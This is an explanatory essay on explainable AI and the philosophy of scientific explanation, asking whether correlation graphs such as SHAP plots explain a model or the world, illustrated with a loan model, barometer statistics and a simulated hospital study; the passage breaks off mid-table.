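# Does a correlation graph explain a machine-learning model's behaviour? The dispute over what explainability should mean

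## What is a correlation graph, and what could it be explaining?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Researchers present much of this work as graphs, such as curves, scatter plots and heat maps, that show which inputs go together with which outputs. The term *correlation graph* covers any plot showing that two quantities vary together. Critics hold that such graphs describe a pattern without explaining anything, while defenders hold that they explain the model, or enough of it for the purpose at hand.

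### Models and features

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into an output, learned from examples instead of written by a programmer. In supervised learning, the most common approach, a training algorithm takes a large collection of inputs paired with correct outputs and adjusts the rule until it reproduces those outputs well. A bank might supply records of past borrowers, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and get a model that assigns a risk score to any new applicant. Each input variable, such as age, income or debt, is called a feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for dividing credit for an output among the features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function *f* that takes a list of features and returns a single number. They assume nothing about how *f* works internally, so it may be a deep neural network or a set of decision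 trees.

Models are trained to predict accurately, and they can learn any regularity in the data that helps them do so. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a data set in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it might label everything orange a basketball and still do well on new pictures from the same source. Correlations in the data therefore shape the model during training. An analyst who later plots the model's inputs against its outputs will also find correlations, some of which may involve inputs that the model never uses.

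### Measuring and drawing a correlation

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*. For each case, take the distance of the first quantity from its average and the distance of the second from its own average, and multiply the two. The mean of these products is the covariance. Dividing it by the two standard deviations (the typical distances from the average) removes the units:

r = cov(X, Y) / (σX · σY)

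The correlation coefficient lies between −1 and 1. At 1 all the points lie on a rising straight line, and at −1 they lie on a falling one. At 0 there is no straight-line relation, though there may be a curved one. Philosophers often use "correlation" more broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), two events correlate whenever they are not independent, which means that learning of one changes the probability of the other. In both senses, correlation is symmetric: if X correlates with Y, then Y correlates with X to the same degree. Correlation alone therefore does not show which, if either, affects the other.

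Five kinds of graph recur in the dispute. A scatter plot has one dot per case, positioned by its values for two quantities. A correlation heat map is a grid with the same variables along both sides, and the colour of each cell shows the correlation coefficient for one pair. A partial dependence plot is a curve of the model's average output as an analyst sets one feature to each of its values in turn. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of an online textbook, the curve for a model of daily bicycle rentals climbs with temperature up to about 20 °C, flattens, and dips slightly near 30 °C.

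SHAP, a widely used method, splits each output among the features using a rule from game theory. Its bee-swarm plot has a row for each feature, with a dot in the row for every case. The dot's horizontal position shows the share of the output credited to that feature, and its colour shows the feature's value. The remaining kind of graph is used for neural networks, which are models built from layers of many simple computing units. It plots the activity of one unit, or a group of units, against a label such as "this picture contains a dog".

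### A loan model that does not use rent

A small invented example brings out the difficulty. A bank's model receives two features for each applicant, debt and monthly rent, and its output is a risk score:

output = 2 × debt

Rent does not appear in the formula. Debt and rent are both standardised, so 0 is the average applicant's value and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Among the bank's applicants, the two correlate at 0.8.

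In a plot of the output against rent, the dots form a clear upward band, and the best straight line through them rises by 1.6 points of risk for each standard deviation of rent. The covariance of the two is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the standard deviations of output and rent are 2 and 1, so the correlation coefficient is 1.6 / (2 × 1) = 0.8. Doubling debt changes the scale of the output but not its correlation with rent. But an applicant with debt 1 and rent 1 gets a score of 2, and the score is still 2 if a clerk changes the rent entry to −1. If the clerk changes the debt entry to −1 instead, the score drops to −2.

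The plot records observation: it shows the scores of people who happen to have high rents. The clerk performs an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes this as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone, which is what a randomised drug trial attempts when a coin flip decides who takes the drug. The outside process need not involve a person at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out. Causal theorists mark an intervention with the operator "do". Reading averages off the best-fit line, the two quantities in the loan example come apart:

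average output, given that rent = 1: 1.6

average output, given do(rent = 1): 0

The first figure is high because people with high rents tend to have high debts. The second is the average over all applicants, because overwriting the rent entry doesn't change anyone's debt.

Debt and rent may correlate because some applicants live in expensive cities, where rents are high and people borrow more. The cost of living would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate though neither affects the other. It raises rent, and it raises the score by raising debt. Holding debt fixed removes the correlation between rent and the score, because applicants with the same debt get the same score whatever rent they pay. Philosophers say that debt "screens off" rent from the output.

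But high rent might instead drive people into debt, in which case moving to a cheaper flat would eventually lower the debt and so the score. The scatter plot would look the same, and debt would still screen off rent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's true features from the numbers fed to the algorithm. Those numbers are causes of the output, however the true features affect one another. "Changing rent alone" therefore means changing the rent entry and keeping the debt entry, which has no effect on this model's output in either case.

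The pattern also appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health-survey records of 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index. They then computed SHAP values in two ways, one based on interventions and the other on observed correlations. The interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while the observational values gave it some, only because it correlates with features the model uses. Two bee-swarm plots of the same model can therefore differ on whether a feature matters, even when both are calculated correctly.

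### Four things the graph might explain

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the thing that explains it the explanans. In "her score is high because her debt is high", the score is the explanandum and the debt, together with the model's formula, is the explanans. A correlation graph is a candidate explanans, but its explanandum is often left unspecified, and there are at least four possibilities.

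The graph could be explaining a fact about the world, such as why some borrowers default. The model is then only an instrument for studying borrowers. In a medical example from Chen and colleagues, researchers want to find the genes that determine how leukaemia cells respond to a drug, and do not care which model they train to do it. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. She needs an explanation of the bank's own model, whether or not that model is right about borrowers.

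Readers can easily mistake a graph about a model for evidence about the world. SHAP's documentation page *beeswarm plot* shows a graph for a model trained to predict who earned over $50,000 in the 1990s, and comments that young people are less likely to earn that much. That may well be true, but the dots show contributions to the model's output, so the comment needs separate evidence about people. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction between a model's causal structure and that of the phenomenon it models "crucial but easily overlooked".

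The thing being explained may instead be the model's overall behaviour, meaning how its output depends on its features across all possible inputs. For the loan model, a complete explanation is that the output is twice the debt and depends on nothing else. Nobody can describe a large model so briefly, so researchers look for something simpler that approximates it. *Fairwashing* (2019) gives the example of a decision tree that approximates a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow or whose owner keeps them secret.

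Explaining a single output is different from explaining a model's overall behaviour. If an applicant asks why she scored 2.4 when the average is 0, the answer is that her debt is 1.2 standard deviations above average and the model doubles that number. This model is so simple that the explanation has the same form for every applicant. A different model might count debt only for applicants under thirty. Debt would then affect that model's overall behaviour, but not a fifty-year-old's score. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) treats explaining a model and explaining an outcome as separate problems.

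The last thing a correlation graph could be explaining is the network's internal workings, the steps by which it gets from its inputs to its output. Knowing the input-output behaviour is not enough to determine these steps. For example, a tiny network could have two internal units, one computing debt + rent and the other debt − rent, and add their results. The rents cancel, so the output is 2 × debt, the same as the bank's formula for every applicant. A plot of the first unit's activity against rent would show a correlation of about 0.95, stronger than the one between rent and the output. The network does use rent in its calculation, but rent has no effect on the score. Someone who had seen only that plot could easily conclude that the network penalises high rents.

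Researchers can go beyond such plots by running experiments. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a team at Charles River Analytics that probes a network's internal activity for concepts familiar to the user, then systematically includes or removes them to see how they affect the network's operation.

### The dispute and the word "explainable"

The parties disagree about whether a correlation graph explains any of these four things, and about what researchers who promise "explainability" owe the people they promise it to.

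*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) takes the critics' side on the first point. Rudin's argument is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model computes. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race. A second model built on race could imitate its predictions fairly well, and a judge might then read that a defendant is "predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the original model did not use race. Rudin would call many such products "summary statistics" or "trends" rather than explanations. She does not say they are useless, but she objects to what the word "explanation" leads people to believe.

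The opposing case is that some of these graphs show causal relationships in the model. The maker of a partial dependence plot sets the feature's value and records what the model does, rather than observing which values occur together. The textbook chapter on these plots concludes that the relationship shown is causal for the model, though not necessarily for the real world. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* likewise treats many methods applied after training as ways of uncovering causal properties of a model. This defence does not apply to the scatter plot of score against rent. But "correlation graph" covers plots based on quite different evidence, so a verdict on one kind may not apply to another.

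Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) take an intermediate position in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They compare simplified models of a complex system to a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, which a trained professional can use to answer "what if" questions without help. They consider this valuable but distinguish it from explanation as philosophers and sociologists understand the term.

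A funding programme did much to make the second question important. Computer scientists had worked on explanation since at least the 1970s, when AI systems reasoned by explicit logical steps and could print out a trace of them. Machine-learning systems performed better but produced no such trace. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, published a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). Its stated goal was to enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The four-year programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective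 explanations, and because the teams were interested in how people explain things to one another.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit DARPA's programme with turning an existing idea into a formal research enterprise. They also hold that it brought post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model after training, into the mainstream, while models simple enough to follow directly became an afterthought. DARPA's call had nevertheless listed building more interpretable models as one of three strategies. The other two were deep networks that learn more explainable features and methods that experiment on a finished black box from outside.

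The call did settle the audience. DARPA's example was an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from an algorithm and needs to understand why, not the engineer who built it. The programme therefore measured success by how clear and useful people found an explanation, how well they could then predict the system's behaviour, whether they did their task better and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. Rudin's test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the computation, without considering the reader, and the rent plot fails it. On DARPA's measures, the plot could rate highly for clarity, and it would do badly only when somebody asked applicants to predict how entering a different rent would change their score.

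## What do philosophers of science require of an explanation?

The main theories of scientific explanation agree that an account can be true and well supported and still be "merely descriptive". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide, which can describe a species of bird accurately in every detail without explaining why the species looks or behaves as it does. A good field guide would also do well on Rudin's test of faithfulness and DARPA's tests of clarity and usefulness, so an account can pass those tests without being an explanation.

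In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) say that an explanation answers "why?" rather than only "what?". Most later theories began as attempts to repair or replace their account of what an answer to "why?" must contain. The debate concerns explanations of why single events or general patterns occur, not other uses of the word, such as explaining how to bake a pie.

### Deriving the outcome from a law

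Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological theory ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") treats an explanation as an argument. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gives its form:

L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)

C1, C2, …, Ck (particular facts)

therefore E (the explanandum)

The premises must be true, E must follow from them logically, and E must not follow without the laws. For example, an astronomer can derive where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities.

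Requiring a law excludes some true generalisations. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" can help explain why a particular sample expanded. Hempel contrasts this with "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which does not explain why any member is bald, even if it is true. He never found a satisfactory way to distinguish laws from other true generalisations, and no later proposal has won general acceptance. This matters for correlation graphs because a pattern in one bank's records may be more like the generalisation about the school board than a law.

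Hempel offered a second version of the theory for cases where the laws are statistical. Suppose that most people with a streptococcus infection recover quickly if they take penicillin, and that John Jones took it and recovered. The premises do not guarantee his recovery, but they make it highly probable, which Hempel considered enough to explain it. On his account, they would not have explained it if the probability of recovery had been below one half.

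Both versions rest on the idea that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. Hempel concluded that explanation and prediction have the same structure and differ only in whether we already know the event happened. If he was right, any law that lets us predict an outcome can also explain it.

Several counterexamples target exactly this conclusion. The best known is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. When the sun stands at a given angle above the horizon, the shadow's length follows from the pole's height:

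shadow = height / tan(angle)

The derivation seems to explain the shadow. But the equation can also be rearranged to derive the pole's height, as height = shadow × tan(angle), and hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres tall. Both derivations satisfy Hempel's conditions. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, traces the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Likewise, in the bank's loan model, an applicant with a score of 2 must have a debt of 1, but her score is not the reason for her debt.

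The second counterexample concerns relevance. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) imagined a man, John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who does so avoids pregnancy, so Jones will avoid it too. The argument is valid, its premises are true, and the generalisation has no exceptions. But it does not explain why Jones avoids pregnancy, since men do not become pregnant with or without the pills. Salmon also described a man with a cold who takes vitamin C and recovers within a week, as almost everyone with a cold does anyway. Hempel also required the premises to be as specific as possible, but Salmon argued that this did not exclude such cases.

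A third group of cases involves correlations directly. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides follow the moon's position and phase, and they could have built Hempel-style derivations from that regularity. Salmon judged that they had no explanation until Newton supplied the causal connection. A falling barometer gives good grounds for predicting a storm, but Salmon holds in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that it does nothing to explain one.

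### Salmon's statistical relevance theory

Wesley Salmon's first response to these problems was to drop the idea that an explanation is an argument, because adding an irrelevant premise to a valid argument leaves it valid, while adding an irrelevant factor to an explanation spoils it. He proposed that an explanation needs the set of factors that change the probability of the outcome. Of the main theories, this one is the closest to the view that correlations explain.

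Take a population A, an outcome B and a property C. C is statistically relevant to B within A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

C is relevant to B within A if learning that a member of A also has C changes the probability of B. Taking the pill is relevant to pregnancy among women, but among men it leaves the probability of pregnancy at zero, so it is irrelevant in Jones's case. This resolves the pill case without appealing to causes.

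A single relevant factor is not yet an explanation, however. To explain why a particular member of A has B, Salmon required

1. the probability of B in A as a whole;
2. a division of A into groups, with the probability of B in each, such that these probabilities differ and no further division of any group would change them;
3. the group to which the individual belongs.

Salmon calls a group that meets the condition in the second item "homogeneous". In the streptococcus example, suppose that penicillin helps only patients whose strain is not resistant to it, and that nothing else affects recovery. Treated patients with a non-resistant strain then form one group, and everyone else forms another because their chances of recovery are all the same. Dividing the second group into the three remaining combinations of treatment and strain would add distinctions that don't affect the chance of recovery.

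Unlike Hempel, Salmon did not require an explanation to make the outcome highly probable. Half of all patients might recover quickly, but only a tenth of the untreated, resistant ones. If a patient in that second group recovers quickly, Salmon's theory explains her recovery by giving her group and its probability of quick recovery. The same information would have explained her failure to recover quickly. Salmon accepted this odd consequence. When an outcome is a matter of chance, as in radioactive decay, no hidden factor separates the atoms that decay from those that do not, and we understand the rare result as well as the common one.

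Homogeneity is a demanding condition. Salmon distinguished classes that cannot be divided further, even in principle, from classes that people do not know how to divide or do not think worth dividing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more data in economics and sociology will almost always reveal another relevant division. A two-variable plot of borrowers is much further from homogeneity, because whoever draws it has usually not looked for other divisions.

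### The barometer in numbers

The barometer shows how the theory sorts one correlation from another. Suppose that atmospheric pressure is low on 20% of days. Storms follow 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest. The barometer is good but imperfect: it falls on 95% of low-pressure days and on 5% of the others. In 1,000 days the counts are

| Pressure | Barometer | Days | Storms | Share with a storm |
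|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | 190 | 152 | 0.80 |
| Low | Does not fall | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Not low | Falls | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Not low | Does not fall | 760 | 76 | 0.10 |

The barometer falls on 230 days, and storms follow 156 of them, a share of 0.68. On the other 770 days there are 84 storms, or 0.11. A plot of storms against barometer readings would show this large difference, and by Salmon's definition the barometer is relevant to storms among days in general.

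Once pressure is fixed, the barometer makes no difference to how often storms occur, which is on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days whether or not the needle falls. Pressure therefore screens off the barometer, as debt screens off rent in the loan model. The barometer does not screen off pressure, because even among days when the needle falls, storms follow 80% of those with low pressure and 10% of the others.

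Salmon's explanation of a storm on a low-pressure Tuesday therefore leaves out the barometer. It gives the overall probability of a storm, 0.24, the probability in each of the two pressure groups, 0.80 and 0.10, and the fact that Tuesday belonged to the first group. So the barometer's correlation with storms does not count as explanatory even under the theory that gives correlations the largest role, although a person who had never measured pressure could not know this.

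### Why Salmon gave the theory up

Contrary to what Salmon had assumed, a complete set of relevance relations does not capture the causes, because different causal arrangements can produce identical statistics. In the real case, pressure is a common cause of the needle's fall and the storm. In an imaginary world, the needle might instead control the pressure, and the pressure control the storms. If the needle fell on 230 days in 1,000, and low pressure resulted on 190 of those days and on 10 of the rest, the counts in the table and the screening off would be exactly the same as in the real case.

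An experiment could distinguish the real world from the fairy tale. If someone pushed the barometer needle down on randomly chosen days, storms would follow 24% of the time in the real world, the same as on any other day, and 68% of the time in the fairy tale.

Statistical relevance is also symmetric, as correlation is, so storms are relevant to barometer readings and the length of a shadow is relevant to the height of the flagpole that casts it. Relevance therefore cannot establish that the flagpole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the reverse, unless something outside the statistics supplies a direction.

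By 1984 Salmon had come to describe explanation as a "two-stage affair" in which an investigator first collects the relevance relations and then gives a causal account of why they hold. Woodward reports in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* that, on this new position, the statistics are evidence for the causal claims, and only the causal claims explain. Salmon restated the view in 1997, writing that relevance relations without information about connecting causal processes "lack explanatory import", and that causal processes without relevance relations lack it too.

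### Following the causal process

That last concession came from problems with the replacement, the causal-mechanical theory. This theory explains an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led up to it or make it up. A causal process can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, but a distortion in a moving shadow vanishes unless somebody keeps producing it, so the shadow is only a "pseudo-process". An interaction is a meeting of two processes that changes both.

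Colliding billiard balls fit this description well, but the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used them in 1995 to show what it leaves out. A cue stick passes both momentum and a smudge of chalk to the ball, which carries both across the table. Only the momentum explains where the next ball goes, but nothing in the definition of a causal process distinguishes it from the chalk. John Jones's pill raises the same problem. It dissolves in his stomach and enters his blood, which is a causal process, but one with no bearing on his failure to become pregnant.

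Salmon's theory also has difficulty with large systems. Woodward objects that it does not specify how much of the underlying process an explanation of such a system must include. Nobody can follow every collision among the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas, but it would be useless to say only that gases consist of molecules that collide. Physicists instead make general assumptions about how molecular speeds are distributed and derive the gas's behaviour from them.

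### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's own theory, interventionism, bases explanation on the kind of experiment the prankster performs. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out what the theory requires of an explanation: a true causal generalisation linking C to E, the actual value of C, and a derivation of the actual value of E from the two. The generalisation must also specify how E would change if C took other values. Woodward describes this as answering "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

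The encyclopedia's example is a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At distance r, the strength of its electric field is

field = λ / (2π ε₀ r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length and ε₀ is a constant of nature. Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges, yields this formula when combined with the wire's shape and charge. It also yields the field that the wire would have if someone bent it into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The wire's colour does not come into the explanation, because repainting the wire would leave the field as it was.

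This test handles the awkward cases the same way. Taking away Jones's pills would not make him pregnant. Wiping off the chalk would not noticeably redirect the billiard ball, but changing the ball's momentum would. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but moving a lamp to change the shadow does not change the pole. In the loan model, "score = 2 × debt" gives an applicant with a debt of 1.2 her score of 2.4, and it also gives the score she would have received with any other debt entry. The best-fit line "score = 1.6 × rent" describes the same applicants fairly well, but it gives the wrong score when someone changes a rent entry.

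Woodward requires only that an explanatory generalisation be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under some range of interventions. It need not be a law. For example, Hooke's law, on which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds until the spring breaks and explains within that range. Explanations become deeper as they answer more what-if questions about the same phenomenon. Galileo's formula for a falling body gives its speed from the time elapsed, while Newton's law of gravitation also gives the speed the body would have had if the earth were heavier.

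Covering more cases doesn't by itself make an explanation deeper. Combining Galileo's formula with Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, would cover more cases than either law alone but reveal nothing new about what the pressure depends on. Similarly, a plot with a million dots instead of a thousand would cover more cases but reveal nothing new about what the model's behaviour depends on.

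Critics have made two main complaints. Some ask what makes claims about hypothetical interventions true, and interventionists have mostly declined to give a metaphysical answer. Others argue that the theory always favours the most detailed explanation available, since a description of every molecule in a gas would answer more what-if questions than a description of its temperature and pressure. Woodward has replied to the second complaint, but philosophers who study mechanisms also disagree about how much detail an explanation should contain.

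### Parts and how they work together

From the 1990s, the new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, based their theory of explanation on biology, which has few strict laws. They hold that to explain a phenomenon, one must describe the parts of the mechanism that produces it, what each part does, and how their arrangement in space and time brings about the result. Their standard example is the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. To explain it, they describe the cell's membrane, the ions on either side of it, and the order in which channels in the membrane open and close.

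By this standard, a correct causal claim may still not be an adequate explanation. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery, which satisfies Woodward's basic requirement, without revealing how the drug works. Craver called Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's celebrated mathematical theory of the action potential a "mechanism sketch" because its equations gave ion channels a role but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability similarly aim to identify the mechanisms inside neural networks.

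Extra detail can make an explanation worse. Smoking causes lung cancer through many carcinogens. An explanation that names one of them covers only the cases due to that substance, while one that cites smoking covers nearly all, and also identifies what a public health campaign should try to change. Craver and David Kaplan have since tried to define when a mechanistic explanation is complete, without requiring it to describe everything down to quantum physics.

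Michael Strevens starts with all the physical influences on an event and removes whatever is not needed to entail that it happened. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, leaves out the exact path of each splinter. Strevens does not allow so much detail to be removed that only "a rock or a sonic boom" remains, because the two processes are too different physically. Critics doubt that physics provides a clear standard for this kind of similarity. They also point out that biologists apply the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey to very different pairs of animals.

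### Unification and context

Philip Kitcher tried to give an account of explanation that did not start from causation. He held that science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many phenomena, which reduces "the number of facts we have to accept as ultimate". The obvious example is Newton's use of the same laws to account for falling bodies and planetary orbits. The patterns must also restrict what can fill them, because a pattern loose enough to derive anything would not unify the phenomena.

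Kitcher answers the flagpole problem by arguing that deriving an object's size from its shadow does not explain the size. We already explain the sizes of things, from mountains to flagpoles, by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. A second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would add to our stock of patterns without giving us any new conclusions. If we used it as a replacement, we would lose conclusions, because many objects cast no usable shadow.

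Eric Barnes found a case in which this accounting fails. In Newtonian mechanics one can derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both derivations use the same laws and the same kinds of information, so they unify equally. Yet we take the present to explain the future and not the reverse. Replying that physics contains no such direction would mean abandoning some of our ordinary causal judgements, which Kitcher had promised to recover.

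Bas van Fraassen denied that any single relation between theory and fact could define explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic, a set of contrasting alternatives, and a relation that makes an answer relevant. "Why is this conductor warped?" can mean "why this one and not that one?" or "why is it warped now when it was straight before?". An engineer who asks may want the cause of the warping or the purpose the shape serves in a power station. A good answer must be true, favour the topic over its alternatives, and compare well with competing answers. It compares badly if one of them makes it statistically irrelevant to the topic.

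Van Fraassen illustrated the role of context with a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length. He suggested that, in this context, the shadow explains the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's desire for such a shadow explains the height, and that this desire came before the tower and so could be an ordinary cause of it. They also objected that van Fraassen had put no limit on the relevance relation, so an astrologer could define a relation of "astral influence" and use the positions of the planets to explain the time of anyone's death.

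Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules out astral influence. But then the science mostly decides what counts as an explanation, and the theory offers little help when scientists themselves disagree about that. The point about contrasts has lasted better, partly because rival theories can adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* observes that once the contrast is explicit, it may be an objective matter whether a given answer accounts for it. A rejected applicant can ask why she scored higher than the average applicant, or why she scored higher than her neighbour, and the loan model's formula determines a definite answer to each question.

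### Explanations without causes

Some philosophers think that not all explanations cite causes, though much of this history suggests they do. In Marc Lange's example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children because 23 is not divisible by three. Details about her hands or the fruit would not improve that explanation. In another much-discussed example, nobody could take a walk through the city of Königsberg that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved in 1736 that this was impossible because of how the bridges connected the city's four landmasses. Each time a walker passes through a landmass, they enter by one bridge and leave by another. At most two landmasses, where the walk begins and ends, can therefore have an odd number of bridges, but all four in Königsberg did.

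Physics may supply further cases of non-causal explanation. Woodward argues that in special relativity a fast-moving clock runs slow because of the geometry of space and time, and that no force or causal process slows it down. Philosophers still dispute whether any such explanation is truly non-causal. Strevens holds that apparently non-causal explanations work by conveying causal information.

If non-causal explanations exist, the objection that correlation is not causation is not enough to settle whether a graph explains. But these examples do little to support correlation graphs, because each identifies something on which the outcome depends. The mother would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, and an extra bridge in the right place would have made the Königsberg walk possible. We can work this out even when we have no physical intervention in mind, but we cannot learn from a plot of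 correlations what would be different if one of the correlated things changed.

The loan model could be explained in either way, and neither explanation involves rent. As a program running on a bank's computer, the model turns a debt entry into a score by a causal process. As a mathematical function, it gives 2.4 for a debt of 1.2 because twice 1.2 is 2.4, which looks more like the strawberry example.

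### A bare correlation graph

Suppose someone draws a correlation heat map from the thousand days of weather. The coefficient is 0.56 for barometer and storm, 0.66 for pressure and storm, and 0.86 for barometer and pressure. The first two cells would have similar colours, although only the second pairs the storm with its cause. Whether the first cell explains a storm that followed a falling barometer depends on the theory of explanation.

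| Theory | Does the correlation explain the storm? | What would an explanation need? |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel's statistical version | Yes, if the correlation reflects a law, since a storm has probability 0.68 after a fall | Grounds for treating the pattern as a law and not an accident of the records |
| Statistical relevance | No, since pressure screens off the barometer | All the factors that change the probability of a storm |
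| Causal-mechanical | No, though it is evidence of a causal connection somewhere | The processes that led to the storm |
| Interventionism | No, since moving the needle would not change the weather | A generalisation that holds when someone changes the cause |
| New mechanists | No | The parts of the weather system and their interactions |
| Unification | No, since it is one more fact to derive | A pattern of argument that also yields many other facts |
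| Van Fraassen | Possibly, if the context makes such a correlation relevant | An answer that no rival screens off, as pressure does here |

Peter Railton's position, which the table leaves out, is the most generous to graphs. For any event, Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" containing every relevant cause and law. Nobody writes such a text, but a statement carries explanatory information if it reduces our uncertainty about what the text contains. *Scientific Explanation*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies this idea to correlations. If X and Y correlate, then probably X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. Learning this narrows the possibilities, so the correlation counts as a partial explanation.

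The entry treats this as a reason to doubt Railton's view. On his view, "the ideal text is more than a hundred words long" would partly explain why an atom decayed, and so would the statement that the decay had no cause. Even if we accept Railton's generous standard, how much a bare graph explains depends on which possibilities the reader could already exclude. A rejected applicant who sees the plot of score against rent already knows that her score did not set her rent. She still cannot tell from the plot whether the model penalised the rent itself or responded to something correlated with it, which is what she wanted to know.

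## Does a graph of what a model learned explain the world?

A doctor may train a model on hospital records and plot which features raise its predicted risk to learn what causes a disease. Unlike the rejected applicant, the doctor needs the graph to support a conclusion about patients, not only about the model.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes three purposes for fitting a statistical model to data. Explanatory modelling tests hypotheses about causes. Predictive modelling estimates the outcome for new cases. Descriptive modelling summarises the data without relying on a causal theory.

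The same calculation can serve any of these purposes. A regression, for example, estimates an outcome from a weighted sum of variables, and by itself it captures only associations. Shmueli conjectures that social scientists nearly always test causal hypotheses with association-based models fitted to non-experimental data. They take the direction of causation from their theory.

The best model for predicting may be a poor one for explaining. Shmueli shows this by splitting the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

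expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even with the correct formula. Bias comes from using a wrong formula, and variance comes from estimating a formula on a limited sample. Suppose the correct formula has no bias but a variance of 5, while a simpler one that omits a weak cause has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The simpler formula adds 3 to the noise instead of 5, so it predicts better even though it is wrong. Someone who wants to test a theory should still prefer the correct formula.

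Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, apply this scheme to medical models. They conclude that explainable-AI methods are descriptive. A model can predict well without distinguishing causes from effects, so a method that reveals what it learned is showing associations in the training data.

They use "explanation" to mean knowledge of cause and effect in the world, the kind a patient needs when she asks how to lower her risk of heart disease. Their conclusion leaves open whether the same graph could explain the model.

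### A simulated hospital

With real patients, nobody knows all the causes of a disease. Carriero and colleagues therefore simulated a world in which they chose the causes themselves. In the arrows below, each cause makes its effect more likely:

smoking → hypertension → kidney disease

age → kidney disease

diabetes → kidney disease

diabetes → insulin prescription

age → hospital admission ← kidney disease

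The imaginary task was to diagnose kidney disease among hospital patients from four features: smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. The model's inputs did not include diabetes. Carriero and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 simulated cases with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and tested it on another 100,000.

The model performed well, with an AUROC of 0.80. This means that a randomly chosen patient with the disease had an 80% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. The model was also well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks matched how often the disease occurred. Carriero and colleagues then computed SHAP values for all the training cases and drew a bee-swarm plot, in which three of the four rows would mislead a reader looking for causes.

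Smoking ranked last in importance, although it causes kidney disease in this world. It does so only by causing hypertension, so once the model has the hypertension entry, the smoking entry adds little or nothing; hypertension "screens off" smoking. It would be wrong to conclude from the low ranking that quitting smoking does nothing for the kidneys.

Older people had lower predicted risks, so age appeared to protect them, even though Carriero and colleagues had made age a cause of the disease. The reversal came from sampling only hospital patients. To see how this can happen, suppose a town's hospital admits 50% of all people with kidney disease, 10% of younger adults without it, and 50% of older adults without it.

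| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the town | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adults with kidney disease | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Hospital patients | 140 | 500 |
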